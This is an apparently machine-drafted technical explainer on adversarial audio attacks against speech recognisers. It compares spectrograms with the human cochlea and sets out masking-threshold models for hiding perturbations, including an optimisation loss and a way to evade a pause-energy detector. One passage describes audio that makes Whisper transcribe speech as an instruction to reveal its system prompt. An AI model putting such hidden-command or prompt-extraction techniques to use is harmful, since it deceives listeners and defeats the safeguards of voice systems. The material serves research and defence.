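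Small colour changes in a spectrogram don't guarantee that a perturbation is inaudible either. The successful examples of Schönherr and colleagues had an SNR of 15.9 dB when the attack ignored the hearing thresholds and 21.8 dB when it could exceed them by up to 20 dB. Wherever the perturbation is that far below the speech, it changes the level by at most 1.5 dB and 0.7 dB respectively. Both changes are less than a fiftieth of an 80 dB colour scale, so a reader would struggle to tell the two spectrograms apart. Listeners could tell the two versions apart, and they rated the one made without thresholds lowest in all nine comparisons.

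### How the settings hide or reveal a change

Whoever draws a spectrogram chooses its colour range. Suppose the loudest point is at 60 dB and the perturbation raises a 20 dB component to 30.4 dB. The change covers about an eighth of the scale if the range is 80 dB, and about a quarter if it is 40 dB. If the range is 30 dB, everything up to 30 dB gets the bottom colour, and almost the whole change disappears.

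Frame length also affects which sounds stand out. Lengthening the frame from 25 milliseconds to the 128 milliseconds that Qin and colleagues use makes a faint steady whistle stand out about 7 dB further above steady noise, because the whistle stays in one row of the spectrogram while the noise spreads over five times as many rows. A single click stands out about 7 dB less, because the frame contains the same click and five times as much noise. Longer frames can also hide a hiss in a 50-millisecond gap between words, because every frame that covers the gap includes some of the surrounding speech.

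Many published figures are mel spectrograms, which pool neighbouring frequencies. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) attack software that sorts music by genre. They compute 257 rows of frequencies for an ordinary spectrogram and 64 for a mel spectrogram of the same clip. If a mel band contains one row at 50 dB and another that rises from 20 to 30.4 dB, the band's energy rises by only 1%, or 0.04 dB. The auditory filters pool energy too, so this loss of detail may bring the picture closer to what people hear. Mel scaling also squeezes the high frequencies. By a common formula, the range from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz takes up half the height of an ordinary spectrogram but only a quarter of a mel spectrogram, so a hiss in that range is easier to overlook.

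### Traces in the pauses

In some studies the alteration is visible. Zesheng Chen's *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) examines FAKEBOB, an attack on software that checks a speaker's identity by voice. FAKEBOB adds a perturbation that makes the software accept an impostor as the legitimate user. It keeps the perturbation quiet by capping the amplitude of every sample. In Chen's example the cap is 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1.

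The original and adversarial waveforms look the same when plotted in full. In one stretch of speech, the original's samples reach 0.27, and the cap on the perturbation is 43 dB below that peak. In a pause half a second later, the original's samples stay below 0.0008, and the cap is 8 dB above that level. Plots of 32 milliseconds from each stretch show that the perturbation barely changes the speech but dominates the pause.

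The mel spectrograms, drawn with 25-millisecond frames, also look similar, except that the blue background of the altered recording is lighter. A spectrogram of the perturbation alone is an almost even blue at all times and frequencies, much like white noise. The perturbation is clearest at high frequencies, where a clean recording has little energy once the speaker stops. In the pause, the energy above 7,000 Hz, on the scale of Chen's STFT, rose from 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ in the original to 5.6 × 10⁻³ in the altered version, a factor of about 730, or 29 dB.

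Chen built a detector on this difference. It calculates the energy above a chosen frequency in every frame and takes the lowest value, which normally comes from a pause. If that value is more than three standard deviations above the average for trusted recordings, the detector flags the file. In tests on two kinds of speaker verification system, it raised no false alarms and missed 0.053% of the altered recordings for one system and none for the other. An attacker who knows the method can evade it by leaving the quietest frame untouched. Chen suggests measuring the second-quietest frame instead, but the attacker could then leave that one untouched too. The method also needs clean recordings, because a fan or a poor microphone could fill the pauses with high-frequency noise.

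Noise 43 dB below the peaks of the speech may be inaudible in an ordinary room, so a lighter background in the spectrogram does not prove that people hear the perturbation. Chen's result shows that software can find traces that a listener might miss, so an alteration can be inaudible to people and still easy to detect.

The blog post *Producing adversarial audio* describes a perturbation that makes Whisper transcribe a spoken warning about sound exposure as an instruction to reveal the system prompt. Comparing the spectrograms of the original and altered clips shows changes in the stretches without speech and almost none in the speech. The post attributes this pattern to Whisper's logarithmic features, which respond most to changes where the recording is quiet. Those stretches also have the least speech to mask the changes. According to the post, people can hear the difference, but most would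 write down the same words for both clips.

### Pictures that look alike and recordings that do not sound alike

Koerich and colleagues directly tested the inference from what people see in a spectrogram to what they hear. They treated the spectrograms of music clips as images and altered them with two methods designed to attack image recognition, one that changes the image in a single step and one that repeats smaller steps. They describe the changes as invisible. The repeated method cut a genre classifier's accuracy from 75.8% to 11.6% on ordinary spectrograms and from 81.9% to 12.1% on mel spectrograms.

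They then turned the altered STFT spectrograms back into sound, using the phase of the original clip because a spectrogram leaves out phase. The reconstruction itself added almost no distortion, since clips reconstructed without an attack had an SNR above 90 dB. The attacked clips had an average SNR of 14.6 dB for the single-step attack and 20.2 dB for the repeated-step attack.

Four people listened to pairs of original and altered clips through desktop speakers and said whether they heard a difference. On average they heard one in every pair, which Koerich and colleagues call disappointing. Most listeners described a small background noise and did not think it changed the genre. The test is tiny, and because every pair contained an altered clip, it cannot show how often people would report a difference between identical clips. It is still good evidence against assuming that a change is inaudible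 because people cannot see it in a spectrogram. The attack altered only the strengths that a spectrogram displays and left the phase alone, so the listeners heard a change that was present in the picture but that viewers could not see.

Kavalerov and colleagues report something similar for speech. They attacked a copy of a network that Amazon researchers had published for detecting a wake word, the word that activates a voice assistant. The added noise sounded like a fricative, a hissing consonant such as "s" or "f", and people could hear it even at an SNR of 25 dB. Noise 25 dB below the speech changes the level by no more than 0.5 dB, so the listeners presumably heard it where the speech was weaker or absent.

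A spectrogram also omits phase, which further separates the picture from the sound. If the 40 dB component and the 30 dB perturbation from the table are a quarter of a cycle apart, the level rises by 0.4 dB, which is hard to see, and the component's phase shifts by 18 degrees, which the spectrogram does not show. In principle, the levels in heavily overlapping frames contain a good deal of information about phase, because each sample contributes to several frames. But a reader cannot recover it by eye, and a mel spectrogram discards much of it. When Koerich and colleagues rebuilt sound from unaltered mel spectrograms, using software to estimate the phase, the average SNR was only 8.7 dB and the music was very noisy. Pooling frequencies caused part of that damage, so the figure does not measure the effect of missing phase alone.

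Abdullah and colleagues used the same gap to make speech unintelligible. They cut a spoken command into windows as short as a millisecond and played each window backwards. Reversal leaves the strength of every frequency within a window unchanged and alters only the phase. They also tried replacing the phases with random ones. Recognisers still transcribed the command. The researchers expected people to hear noise, based on published research about hearing, but they ran no listening study.

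A spectrogram with ordinary frames can show some of the damage done by reversing audio in one-millisecond windows. An ordinary frame of 20 milliseconds covers twenty reversed windows, and the jumps where they meet add energy at frequencies that the original lacked. Comparing single windows is coarse, because the frequencies of a one-millisecond transform are 1,000 Hz apart. The reversal is therefore not clear proof that two sounds can share a spectrogram and differ completely to the ear. The recognisers still worked despite a large change in both the spectrogram and the sound, so overall similarity does not predict a machine's response any better than it predicts a person's.

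### Recognisers start from a spectrogram too

The most serious objection to the argument from the cochlea is that the same argument applies equally well to the recogniser. The values in the first two "space invader" panels are also the features that Kaldi receives. If nearly identical spectrograms guaranteed nearly identical responses, Kaldi would have output the sentence about Disney both times.

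According to *Producing adversarial audio*, Whisper also starts from an STFT and discards the phase. Step 2 of the argument is literally true of such a recogniser, but only approximately true of the cochlea. Step 3 also holds, because the network receives nearly the same numbers for both recordings. But the conclusion is false, because the output changes completely.

A defender could reply that the argument is only about the listener, but step 4 would then need another premise, that the brain does not turn small differences in its input into large differences in what the person hears. The argument may still reach the right conclusion about a particular listener and recording, but the resemblance between the cochlea and the STFT does not support this premise. If anything, the resemblance makes the difference between person and machine harder to explain, because the more alike the two inputs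 are, the more of that difference must arise in later processing.

One could also reply that the ear differs from an STFT in ways that protect people. This may be partly right, but it abandons the original explanation, which relied on their similarity. Researchers can test it by giving a machine a more realistic model of the ear. The networks in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) receive a cochleagram, a kind of spectrogram whose frequency resolution and compression approximate those of the human ear. The researchers computed adversarial changes to the waveform by optimising through the simulated cochlea. They also trained one version of the network on such examples to make it more resistant, which would have been unnecessary if the cochleagram had offered enough protection.

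Kavalerov and colleagues went a stage further and imitated the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. Experiments on ferrets have shown that cells there respond to particular patterns of change across time and frequency, and other experiments suggest that the cortex suppresses background noise. They passed the wake-word network's spectrogram through 48 filters modelled on these cells, hoping this would force an attacker to change the speech audibly to change the output.

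At the same level of distortion, universal perturbations were always less effective against the network with the filters than against the ordinary one, though they still reduced its accuracy, and more so as the noise grew. The design also fed a heavily thinned copy of the ordinary spectrogram back into the network, which gave an attacker a way around the filters. The experiment therefore modestly supports the idea that the later stages of hearing protect people, but it does not support the idea that a resemblance to the STFT protects them.

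### What the listener and the machine each contribute

A correct explanation has to treat the listener and the recogniser separately. A listener does not hear the perturbation if it stays below the masking threshold of the original recording, however different the two spectrograms look. This is why, of the two 10 dB rises described earlier, the listener misses the one beside a strong component of the voice but hears the one in a silent pause. Qin and colleagues calculate the thresholds from an STFT, so the transform is still useful for estimating what a listener will miss.

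The perturbation's direction affects the recogniser more than its size does. With Chen's settings, one second of audio has about 100 frames of 257 frequencies, or 25,700 values before any pooling, so thousands of 0.3 dB shifts can add up if they all favour the target transcription. Language Log's January 2018 post *Adversarial attacks on modern speech-to-text* suggests why training permits this. Engineers train the network to map spectrogram features to speech labels with as few errors as possible on one body of recordings. The network can do this extremely well and still have what the post calls "blind spots" for inputs unlike those recordings.

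*Dompteur* explains that people use only part of an audio signal to understand it, but a recogniser uses everything it receives, so an attacker can alter the parts people don't use.

Masking cannot be the whole explanation, because people also resist perturbations they hear. The noise in Kavalerov's experiment was audible at 25 dB, yet the speech remained perfectly clear, and the same is true of the Whisper example. Abdullah and colleagues point to research showing that people understand speech well in background noise and can attend to one voice among several. Those abilities explain why an audible perturbation seldom changes the words a person hears, but whether the perturbation is audible at all depends on thresholds in the ear.

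## Measurements of the ear: how far the Fourier comparison holds

The argument from the cochlea assumes that the ear computes something like a short-time Fourier transform (STFT). Hearing researchers have measured the cochlea in enough detail to show where this comparison holds and where it fails. Most measurements of its vibrations come from gerbils and mice because, as *Latencies of Pulsed Distortion-Product Otoacoustic Emissions* explains, direct recordings are not feasible in people. The human figures come mainly from listening experiments and electrodes near the cochlea.

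### From vibration to nerve signal

The cochlea is a coiled, fluid-filled tube with a flexible strip, the basilar membrane, running along it. Sound moves the eardrum, and three small bones carry the motion to the fluid. A wave then travels along the membrane from the base, the end nearest the eardrum, towards the apex. The membrane's mass and stiffness change along its length, so the wave grows to a peak at a place that depends on its frequency, then dies out. High frequencies peak near the base and low ones near the apex.

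According to *Mechanics to pre-process information for the fine tuning of mechanoreceptors*, Georg von Békésy saw these waves first in models and then in the ears of humans and other mammals, from mice to elephants. Each frequency in a sound starts a largely independent wave, so different places in the ear respond to different frequencies.

Hair cells sit on the membrane. Each has a bundle of fine projections that bends when the membrane moves, which opens channels in the cell and changes its voltage. According to *Amplification through local critical behavior in the mammalian cochlea* (Alonso, Gianoli and colleagues, 2025), the inner hair cells send nearly all the signals that reach the brain. The outer hair cells lengthen and shorten in time with the sound, and most researchers think this strengthens the vibration. A living cochlea responds 100 to 1,000 times as strongly as a dead one.

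Each auditory nerve fibre carries the signal from one place on the membrane. It fires faster when that place vibrates more strongly, and at low frequencies it fires in time with the individual cycles of the sound.

An STFT that moves forward one sample at a time does much the same. Its successive results at any one frequency are the output of a filter that passes a narrow band around that frequency. The comparison is therefore right about the main point, that both the ear and the STFT split sound by frequency over short stretches of time.

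In *How Exceptional Is the Ear?*, Bergevin, Freeman and Coffin (2025) review popular claims about hearing. They quote a textbook's view that the ear does not perform a strict Fourier analysis but "can be viewed as an approximation" to one. They reject the claim that the ear is highly nonlinear, because too much of its behaviour is close to linear.

### Filters that widen with frequency

To measure an auditory filter, researchers ask people to listen for a tone in noise that has a gap around the tone's frequency. Only noise that gets through the filter can mask the tone, so the tone becomes easier to hear as the gap widens. The rate of improvement shows how wide the filter is. The usual measure is the equivalent rectangular bandwidth (ERB), which is the width of an ideal filter with vertical sides that lets through the same energy. For young people with healthy hearing and sounds at moderate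 levels, it is about

ERB = 24.7 · (4.37f + 1),

in hertz, where f is the centre frequency in kilohertz. The result is 35 Hz at 100 Hz, 133 Hz at 1,000 Hz and 457 Hz at 4,000 Hz. According to *Treatment Tone Spacing and Acute Effects of Acoustic Coordinated Reset Stimulation*, the formula agrees well with masking experiments from about 50 to 15,000 Hz. The study also gives a correction for hearing loss, by which a loss of 50 dB doubles the width.

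Every row of an STFT spectrogram spans the same width in hertz. Qin and colleagues use 128-millisecond frames, which space the rows 7.8 Hz apart. One auditory filter then covers four or five rows at 100 Hz, 17 at 1,000 Hz and 58 at 4,000 Hz.

*Logarithmic Frequency Scaling and Consistent Frequency Coverage* (2018) notes that each ERB takes up the same distance along the membrane, so the formula also shows how the cochlea divides its length among frequencies. About 33 ERBs laid end to end cover the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz. The upper half of an ordinary spectrogram, from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz, covers only six of them.

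The true widths may be smaller. *Across-species differences in pitch perception are consistent with differences in cochlear filtering* uses a different formula, also fitted to human listening data, that gives widths of 79 Hz at 1,000 Hz and 208 Hz at 4,000 Hz. Bergevin and colleagues explain that playing the noise before the tone suggests sharper filters than the older method, which plays both at the same time. Other researchers disputed this at first.

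Verschooten, Desloovere and Joris (2018), in *High-resolution frequency tuning but not temporal coding in the human cochlea*, measured the sharpness of human cochlear filters by passing a needle electrode through volunteers' eardrums. In the nine people who gave usable tuning data, the filters were about 1.6 times as sharp as in cats and chinchillas and 1.3 times as sharp as in macaques, which fits the narrower estimates. But an adversarial perturbation plays at the same time as the speech, so the older, wider estimates are probably the better guide to what the speech will mask. In both formulas, the filters widen with frequency.

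### Between a fixed frame and a wavelet

A filter's response to a click shows how it behaves over time. A common approximation for the auditory filter is the gammatone:

g(t) = tⁿ⁻¹ · e^(−2πb·ERB·t) · cos(2πft), for t ≥ 0, with f in hertz.

The cosine is a tone at the filter's centre frequency. The first factor makes the tone build up from zero, and the second makes it die away, faster for wider filters. Usually n is 4 and b is about 1.02. With these values, the response stays above half its peak height for 18 milliseconds at 100 Hz, but for only 1.4 milliseconds at 4,000 Hz.

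Wavelet analysis has a similar pattern. Its filters are all stretched or squeezed copies of one another, so each filter's width is a fixed fraction of its centre frequency. The table compares the auditory filter with an STFT and a wavelet analysis that both match it at 1,000 Hz.

| Centre frequency | Auditory filter | Duration of its response | STFT | Wavelet analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 35 Hz | 18 ms | 133 Hz | 13 Hz |
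| 1,000 Hz | 133 Hz | 4.9 ms | 133 Hz | 133 Hz |
| 4,000 Hz | 457 Hz | 1.4 ms | 133 Hz | 531 Hz |

The pattern follows from the ERB formula, which adds a constant 24.7 Hz, like the fixed bandwidth of an STFT, to about 0.108 times the frequency, like the proportional bandwidth of a wavelet analysis. The two parts are equal near 230 Hz. The proportional part makes up four fifths of the width by 1,000 Hz and 95% by 4,000 Hz. The cochlea is therefore close to a wavelet analysis over most of the range of speech, but lies between an STFT and a wavelet analysis at the pitch of a voice.

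In a mailing-list post, *About importance of "phase" in sound recognition* (2010), the hearing researcher Roy Patterson wrote that the mathematician Martin Reimann had demonstrated that the cochlea performs a wavelet transform rather than a windowed Fourier transform. Large animals and instruments make stretched versions of the sounds of small ones, and Patterson suggested that an analysis with a built-in scale can cope with the difference. *Processing of acoustical signals via a wavelet-based analysis* (2015) makes the weaker claim that the cochlea only nearly obeys the scaling rule that wavelets require.

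The STFT's fixed width is a design choice, not a limit of Fourier mathematics. *Frame Theory for Signal Processing in Psychoacoustics* (2016) presents a set of linear filters whose widths follow the ERB formula and whose output is enough to rebuild the original sound perfectly. The picture these filters give of a woman's speech closely resembles the one from gammatone filters.

Gammatones are also only an approximation. Bell and Wit (2018), in *Cochlear impulse responses resolved into sets of gammatones*, used them to try to reproduce measured responses of the basilar membrane to clicks. In many of these responses the frequency rises at the start, and the strength often swells and fades several times. A single gammatone does neither. Bell and Wit needed between two and six gammatones for each response, and they acknowledge that some of these may reflect overfitting rather than real resonances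 in the ear.

### A response that depends on level

An STFT is linear. Doubling the amplitude of a recording doubles every value in its STFT, and the STFT of speech plus a perturbation is the sum of their separate STFTs, but neither rule holds for the cochlea's response to sound.

He, Kemp and Ren (2018), in *Timing of the reticular lamina and basilar membrane vibration*, played tones to living gerbils and measured the motion at a place in the cochlea that responds best to about 26,000 Hz. When they raised a tone at that frequency from 30 to 80 dB, its pressure grew more than 300-fold, but the basilar membrane moved only about 23 times as far, and the surface at the top of the outer hair cells only 3.3 times as far. Far below the best frequency, the motion grew in proportion to the sound pressure, so the filter changes shape with level. At the top of the hair cells, a sharp peak at 30 dB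 became broader and moved to lower frequencies as the level rose, and at 80 dB there was no peak.

That place responds to frequencies well above speech. Alonso and colleagues found similar compression at speech frequencies in pieces of cochlea kept working outside the animal. In 78 experiments on tissue from 48 gerbils, the electrical response at the best frequency grew roughly as the cube root of the sound pressure, so raising the sound by 30 dB raised the response by about 10 dB. At frequencies far from the best one, the response again grew in proportion to the sound pressure.

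Kondylidis, Vavakou and van der Heijden (2025) report in *The spatial buildup of nonlinear compression in the cochlea* that the whole ear compresses a range of more than 100 dB into less than 40 dB. They argue that this compression builds up gradually as the wave travels, whereas Alonso and colleagues think that each short stretch of tissue amplifies sound locally.

One sound can also weaken the ear's response to another, an effect called suppression. According to *Suppression of Low-Frequency Tones in the Organ of Corti Vibrations*, a place on the basilar membrane responds less to a tone near its best frequency when a second tone is close to that frequency or up to an octave above it. The second tone does not reduce the place's response to tones below about 0.6 times the best frequency. Kondylidis and colleagues add that loud low-frequency sounds also make the ear less sensitive to much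 higher frequencies. This helps to explain why loud sounds mask more above their own frequency than below it.

The cochlea also creates tones that are not in the sound. Two tones at frequencies f₁ and f₂, where f₂ is the higher, produce others at 2f₁ − f₂ and f₂ − f₁. For example, tones at 1,000 and 1,200 Hz produce distortion tones at 800 and 200 Hz. *Cubic and quadratic distortion products in vibrations of the mouse cochlear apex* notes that these tones affect the auditory nerve and that people can hear them. In Alonso's gerbil tissue, the strongest distortion tones had about 15% of the amplitude of the two original tones, or 16 dB less.

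For sounds with many frequencies, such as speech, the departure from linearity is smaller than these experiments might suggest. *Basilar Membrane Responses to Tones and Tone Complexes* (Versteegh and van der Heijden, 2012) compared single tones with wideband sounds in gerbils and found that the filters were about equally sharp for both. The main difference was a constant shift in the effective level, which a simple model of automatic volume control could predict. The total power of the distortion was at least 13 dB down.

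Wherever an adversarial perturbation is far fainter than the speech, the original and altered recordings have almost the same level, so they should produce almost the same gain in the cochlea. A linear analysis then describes the difference between them fairly well. The analysis is least reliable in pauses, where the perturbation can determine the gain.

### Timing in the nerve

When a person hears a tone below 300 Hz, an auditory nerve fibre fires on almost every cycle, at the same point in the cycle each time, which is called phase locking. At higher frequencies the fibre skips cycles but still tends to fire at the same point. Phase locking weakens between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz and disappears above that, according to *Discrimination of Low-Frequency Tones Employs Temporal Fine Structure*.

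Verschooten and colleagues also measured phase locking in seven volunteers and put its upper limit at about 3,300 Hz in people, compared with 4,100 Hz in macaques and 4,700 Hz in cats. The exact human figure depends on how they lined up the recordings with data from single fibres in animals.

Experts still disagree about the highest frequency at which hearing uses phase locking. In *The upper frequency limit for the use of phase locking*, Shihab Shamma favours a limit of 3,000 to 4,000 Hz. Some animal recordings show weak phase locking up to 8,000 Hz, but only after researchers average thousands of nerve impulses over many minutes. Shamma knows of no natural process that could do this averaging.

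The brain uses phase locking to locate sounds by comparing their timing at the two ears, which works up to about 1,300 Hz. Whether it also uses this timing to recognise pitch and speech has long been disputed. One argument that it does is that phase locking works at all sound levels, while a single fibre's firing rate varies over only a limited range of them. Bergevin and colleagues quote an estimate of 20 to 40 dB for that range, far less than the range of hearing. Verschooten's results weaken this argument somewhat, because sharper human filters make the pattern of firing rates more informative.

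Phase locking makes the ear more like the full STFT than like the spectrogram. The STFT includes phase at every frequency and the spectrogram omits it entirely, while the auditory nerve preserves it only at low and middle frequencies.

### Do listeners beat the Fourier limit?

One well-known experiment appears to rule out the Fourier comparison altogether. It concerns a theorem about how compact a sound can be in time and frequency. Suppose that Δt is the standard deviation of a sound's energy over time and Δf is the standard deviation of its energy over frequency. Then

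Δt · Δf ≥ 1/(4π), or about 0.08.

A tone that swells and fades in a bell-shaped curve reaches the limit exactly. If its Δt is 35 milliseconds, its Δf is 2.3 Hz. Any shorter tone must spread over a wider range of frequencies.

Oppenheim and Magnasco (2013), in *Human Time-Frequency Acuity Beats the Fourier Uncertainty Principle*, tested whether people are subject to the same limit. Their 12 listeners, mostly trained musicians, did five tasks. The first two tested pitch and timing separately, and the next two repeated those tests with a distracting note. In the fifth, each listener heard a test note with two reference notes and had to judge at once both whether the test note was higher or lower than the first reference and whether it came before or after the second, a high note. The test became harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after each mistake.

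From at least 100 trials per session, the researchers calculated each listener's typical error in time, δt, and in frequency, δf, and compared the product δt · δf with the limit of 1/(4π). In the best session, by a professional musician, the product was about 13 times smaller than the limit. An electronic musician judged the timing of 35-millisecond notes to within 3 milliseconds and still beat the limit by a factor of 10, despite a frequency error larger than the notes' own spread in frequency. Composers and conductors usually beat the limit by a factor of two or more, and performers often by only a few per cent.

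Oppenheim and Magnasco concluded that simple linear filters, including the ordinary spectrogram, cannot describe the early stages of hearing. *The Human Auditory System and Audio* (2023) agrees that hearing is more precise than the Fourier limit allows and attributes this to nonlinear processing, such as nerve cells that respond directly to the start of a sound.

Critics replied that the limit does not apply to the task. The theorem is about how far a sound spreads, whereas δt and δf measure how accurately a listener can locate it. Similarly, a careful viewer can find the centre of a millimetre-wide blurred dot in a photograph to within a small fraction of a millimetre. Oppenheim and Magnasco themselves distinguish resolution, the ability to tell two overlapping sounds apart, from precision, the ability to locate a single known sound, and state that they tested only precision.

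Thekkadath and Spanner (2015), in *Comment on "Human Time-Frequency Acuity Beats the Fourier Uncertainty Principle"*, showed that an ordinary windowed Fourier transform can also do the fifth task. The transform turns each note into a blurred patch, and software can then find the patch's peak. For two seconds of sound at 96,000 samples a second, they calculate a product of about 0.000005, roughly 1,200 times smaller than the best listener's. This figure is the spacing of the calculation's grid for a noise-free recording, so it is a poor guide to how well a practical machine would do. The result still shows that beating 1/(4π) on this task does not require a special kind of ear.

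The experiment cannot show that the cochlea's own filters are nonlinear. Finding a peak is a nonlinear step, and a listener also has to turn the ear's output into an answer, so the nonlinearity could enter at that stage, after a linear filter. Direct measurements of the cochlea's vibration do show that its filters are nonlinear.

Hearing researchers made similar points on a mailing list soon after the paper appeared. John Beerends wrote that no uncertainty limit exists for telling sounds apart, and James Johnston argued that only noise limits performance on such a task. In a post to the same discussion, *Human hearing beats the Fourier uncertainty principle*, Lapsley Miller (2013) recalled doctoral research in which listeners came close to the best possible performance on short bursts of noise but never seemed to beat the limit.

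This criticism does not affect the measurements of timing or a follow-up experiment. In *Degraded Time-Frequency Acuity to Time-Reversed Notes*, Oppenheim, Isakov and Magnasco (2013) compared notes that start sharply and fade slowly with the same notes played backwards. Reversal leaves Δt and Δf unchanged, and an STFT with symmetrical frames would locate both kinds equally well. Yet 11 of the 12 listeners judged the timing of the reversed notes less accurately, seven of them significantly so. The researchers infer that hearing is strongly nonlinear, but a gammatone filter is linear and also treats the two directions of time differently. The result is therefore better evidence against symmetrical frames than against linear filters.

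### What the differences mean for an added sound

Because of the difference in filter width, a spectrogram can show more or less detail than a listener hears. Suppose that a voice has components 100 Hz apart around 4,000 Hz, each at 40 dB, and that the perturbation adds 20 dB in every row of a spectrogram with 128-millisecond frames. The gaps between the components visibly brighten, but the energy in an auditory filter 457 Hz wide rises by only about 0.5 dB, which most listeners could not detect.

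The same long frames can also make a burst of hiss 50 milliseconds before a loud word appear masked. A listener may still hear the burst easily, because the word masks sounds only up to about 20 milliseconds before it, and the response of the ear's filters at 4,000 Hz dies away within a few milliseconds.

Shorter frames fix this but create a problem at low frequencies. With the usual fading at its ends, a 20-millisecond frame has an effective width of about 75 Hz at every frequency, which matches the ear only near 470 Hz. A hum at 150 Hz and a voice component at 100 Hz will blur into a single patch. The ear's filters are about 35 to 40 Hz wide there, so a listener may hear the hum separately.

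The ear's compression affects the comparison less than its size suggests, because the colours of a spectrogram already follow a logarithmic scale. The problem is that the compression depends on frequency. If gerbil measurements carry over to people, turning up the volume by 30 dB raises a voice component at 1,000 Hz by about 30 dB at the place in the ear that responds best to 2,000 Hz, but raises an addition at 2,000 Hz by only about 10 dB. The voice then masks the addition better, though during a pause in the voice the extra volume makes the addition easier to hear. In a spectrogram, every point rises by the same 30 dB.

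Suppression also favours the attacker. A spectrogram shows a faint addition at full strength even beside a loud component, which may weaken the ear's response to it. Distortion tones can work against the attacker, because listeners can hear them at frequencies where the spectrogram is blank, but they are unlikely to expose a faint perturbation. If two of its components are at 30 dB, a distortion tone 16 dB weaker is at about 14 dB, which the noise in most rooms would cover.

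Timing is harder to assess. Moving a click by 3 milliseconds near the middle of a 128-millisecond frame changes the level there by about 0.05 dB, which is too small to see in the spectrogram. Yet the best listener in Oppenheim and Magnasco's experiment detected timing shifts of that size between notes. A perturbation can also shift the phase of the speech, and the spectrogram does not show phase. At 500 Hz, the 18-degree shift in the earlier example is a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, and phase-locked nerve fibres can carry that change to the brain.

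People are very sensitive to such small delays between the two ears, but a single-channel recording played through headphones gives both ears the same shift, so a listener cannot detect it by comparing them. At 6,000 Hz, the full STFT still includes the shift in phase, but phase locking in the nerve is probably too weak to carry it. A listener could then detect the change only if it also altered how the sound's strength rises and falls within an auditory filter.

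## Masking models: calculating what can be hidden

For each moment and frequency in a recording, a masking model sets a limit below which the existing sound should make an added sound inaudible. Two attacks use these limits when searching for a perturbation. Qin and colleagues penalise any added sound that exceeds the limits, while Schönherr and colleagues scale back changes that approach the limits. Both teams measure sound levels with a short-time Fourier transform (STFT), but the limits come from experiments on human listeners.

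### From a recording to a masking threshold

Qin and colleagues start a new frame of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, every 32 milliseconds. The STFT gives 1,025 values per frame, at frequencies from 0 to 8,000 Hz. If s(k) is the value at frequency number k and N is 2,048, the level is

p(k) = 10 · log₁₀ |s(k)/N|².

The file does not specify the sound level at the ear, so the researchers add a constant to every level in the speech to make the highest 96 dB. They add the same constant to the perturbation's levels, so a perturbation component 30 dB below the strongest part of the speech is treated as 66 dB.

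The next step is to find the maskers, the components strong enough to hide others. A component counts as a masker if it is at least as strong as its neighbours on either side, lies above the threshold of hearing in quiet, and is the strongest within half a Bark. For the threshold in quiet, the model uses

Q(f) = 3.64 · f^(−0.8) − 6.5 · e^(−0.6(f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 · f⁴,

with f in kilohertz. This gives 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive.

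The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing, up to about 16,000 Hz, into 24 bands. The position of a frequency on the scale is

b(f) = 13 · arctan(0.76f) + 3.5 · arctan((f/7.5)²),

again with f in kilohertz. One Bark spans about 100 Hz at the bottom of the range, 160 Hz around 1,000 Hz and 700 Hz around 4,000 Hz. The scale is useful because masking spreads over roughly the same number of Barks wherever the masker lies, although the spread in hertz varies greatly. In a voice with components 100 Hz apart, each one near 1,000 Hz can be a masker, but near 4,000 Hz only the strongest of several can.

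The model adds the energy of the two neighbouring frequencies to each masker, which gives the masker's level L. The highest level that the masker can hide at another frequency is

T = L − 6.025 − 0.275 · b(masker) + spread.

The spread is 0 dB at the masker's frequency and falls by 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies. Towards higher frequencies, it falls at the same rate if the masker's level L is 40 dB or less, but by only 27 − 0.37 · (L − 40) dB per Bark if L is higher.

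Finally, the model adds up the energies of all these limits and of the threshold in quiet to get the masking threshold, which has one value for each frequency in each frame. Two maskers that could each hide a 40 dB sound at some frequency can together hide a 43 dB sound there.

### A masker at 1,000 Hz

Suppose a voice has a single masker at 1,000 Hz and 80 dB. Its position is 8.51 Bark, so the fixed deduction is 6.025 + 0.275 × 8.51, or 8.4 dB. The masker can hide a sound of up to 71.6 dB at its own frequency.

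At 1,200 Hz, which is 1.19 Bark above the 1,000 Hz masker, the slope for an 80 dB masker is 27 − 0.37 × 40, or 12.2 dB per Bark, so the limit falls by 14.5 dB to about 57 dB. At 800 Hz, which is 1.37 Bark below the masker, the slope is 27 dB per Bark, so the limit falls by 37 dB to about 35 dB. An attacker can therefore add sound that is 22 dB louder at 1,200 Hz than at 800 Hz, although both are 200 Hz from the masker.

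| Frequency of the added sound | Highest level hidden by an 80 dB masker | Highest level hidden by a 60 dB masker |
|---|---|---|
| 800 Hz | 35 dB | 15 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 72 dB | 52 dB |
| 1,200 Hz | 57 dB | 28 dB |

When the masker is 20 dB weaker, the limit falls by 20 dB at 800 Hz but by 29 dB at 1,200 Hz, because the upper slope becomes steeper. A perturbation that stays a fixed number of decibels below the speech therefore cannot make full use of masking.

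### Searching below the threshold

To find the perturbation δ, Qin and colleagues minimise

loss = ℓ(x + δ, target) + α · E(δ).

The first term falls as Lingvo, the Google recogniser under attack, gives the target transcription a higher probability. The second is a penalty for exceeding the masking threshold θ:

E(δ) = average over all frequencies of max(p_δ(k) − θ(k), 0),

where p_δ(k) is the perturbation's level after the shift. Sound below the threshold costs nothing, so the search has no reason to make it any quieter. The weight α determines how much a reduction in audible sound is worth compared with progress towards the target.

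The researchers found this loss hard to minimise from scratch. A large perturbation has to change the transcription and fit under the threshold at thousands of points, and these aims conflict. They therefore split the search into two stages. For the first 1,000 rounds, they set α to zero and gradually lowered a cap on the perturbation's largest sample, much as Carlini and Wagner did. This produced a perturbation that worked and was already fairly small.

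For the next 4,000 rounds they remove the cap and turn on the penalty. The software regularly tests the attack, raising the penalty's weight, α, by a fifth if it works and lowering α by a fifth if it fails. It checks for failure less often, to give the search time to recover. Without a cap, the perturbation can grow where the speech masks it and shrink elsewhere. It can therefore reach higher amplitudes than Carlini and Wagner's and still be harder to hear.

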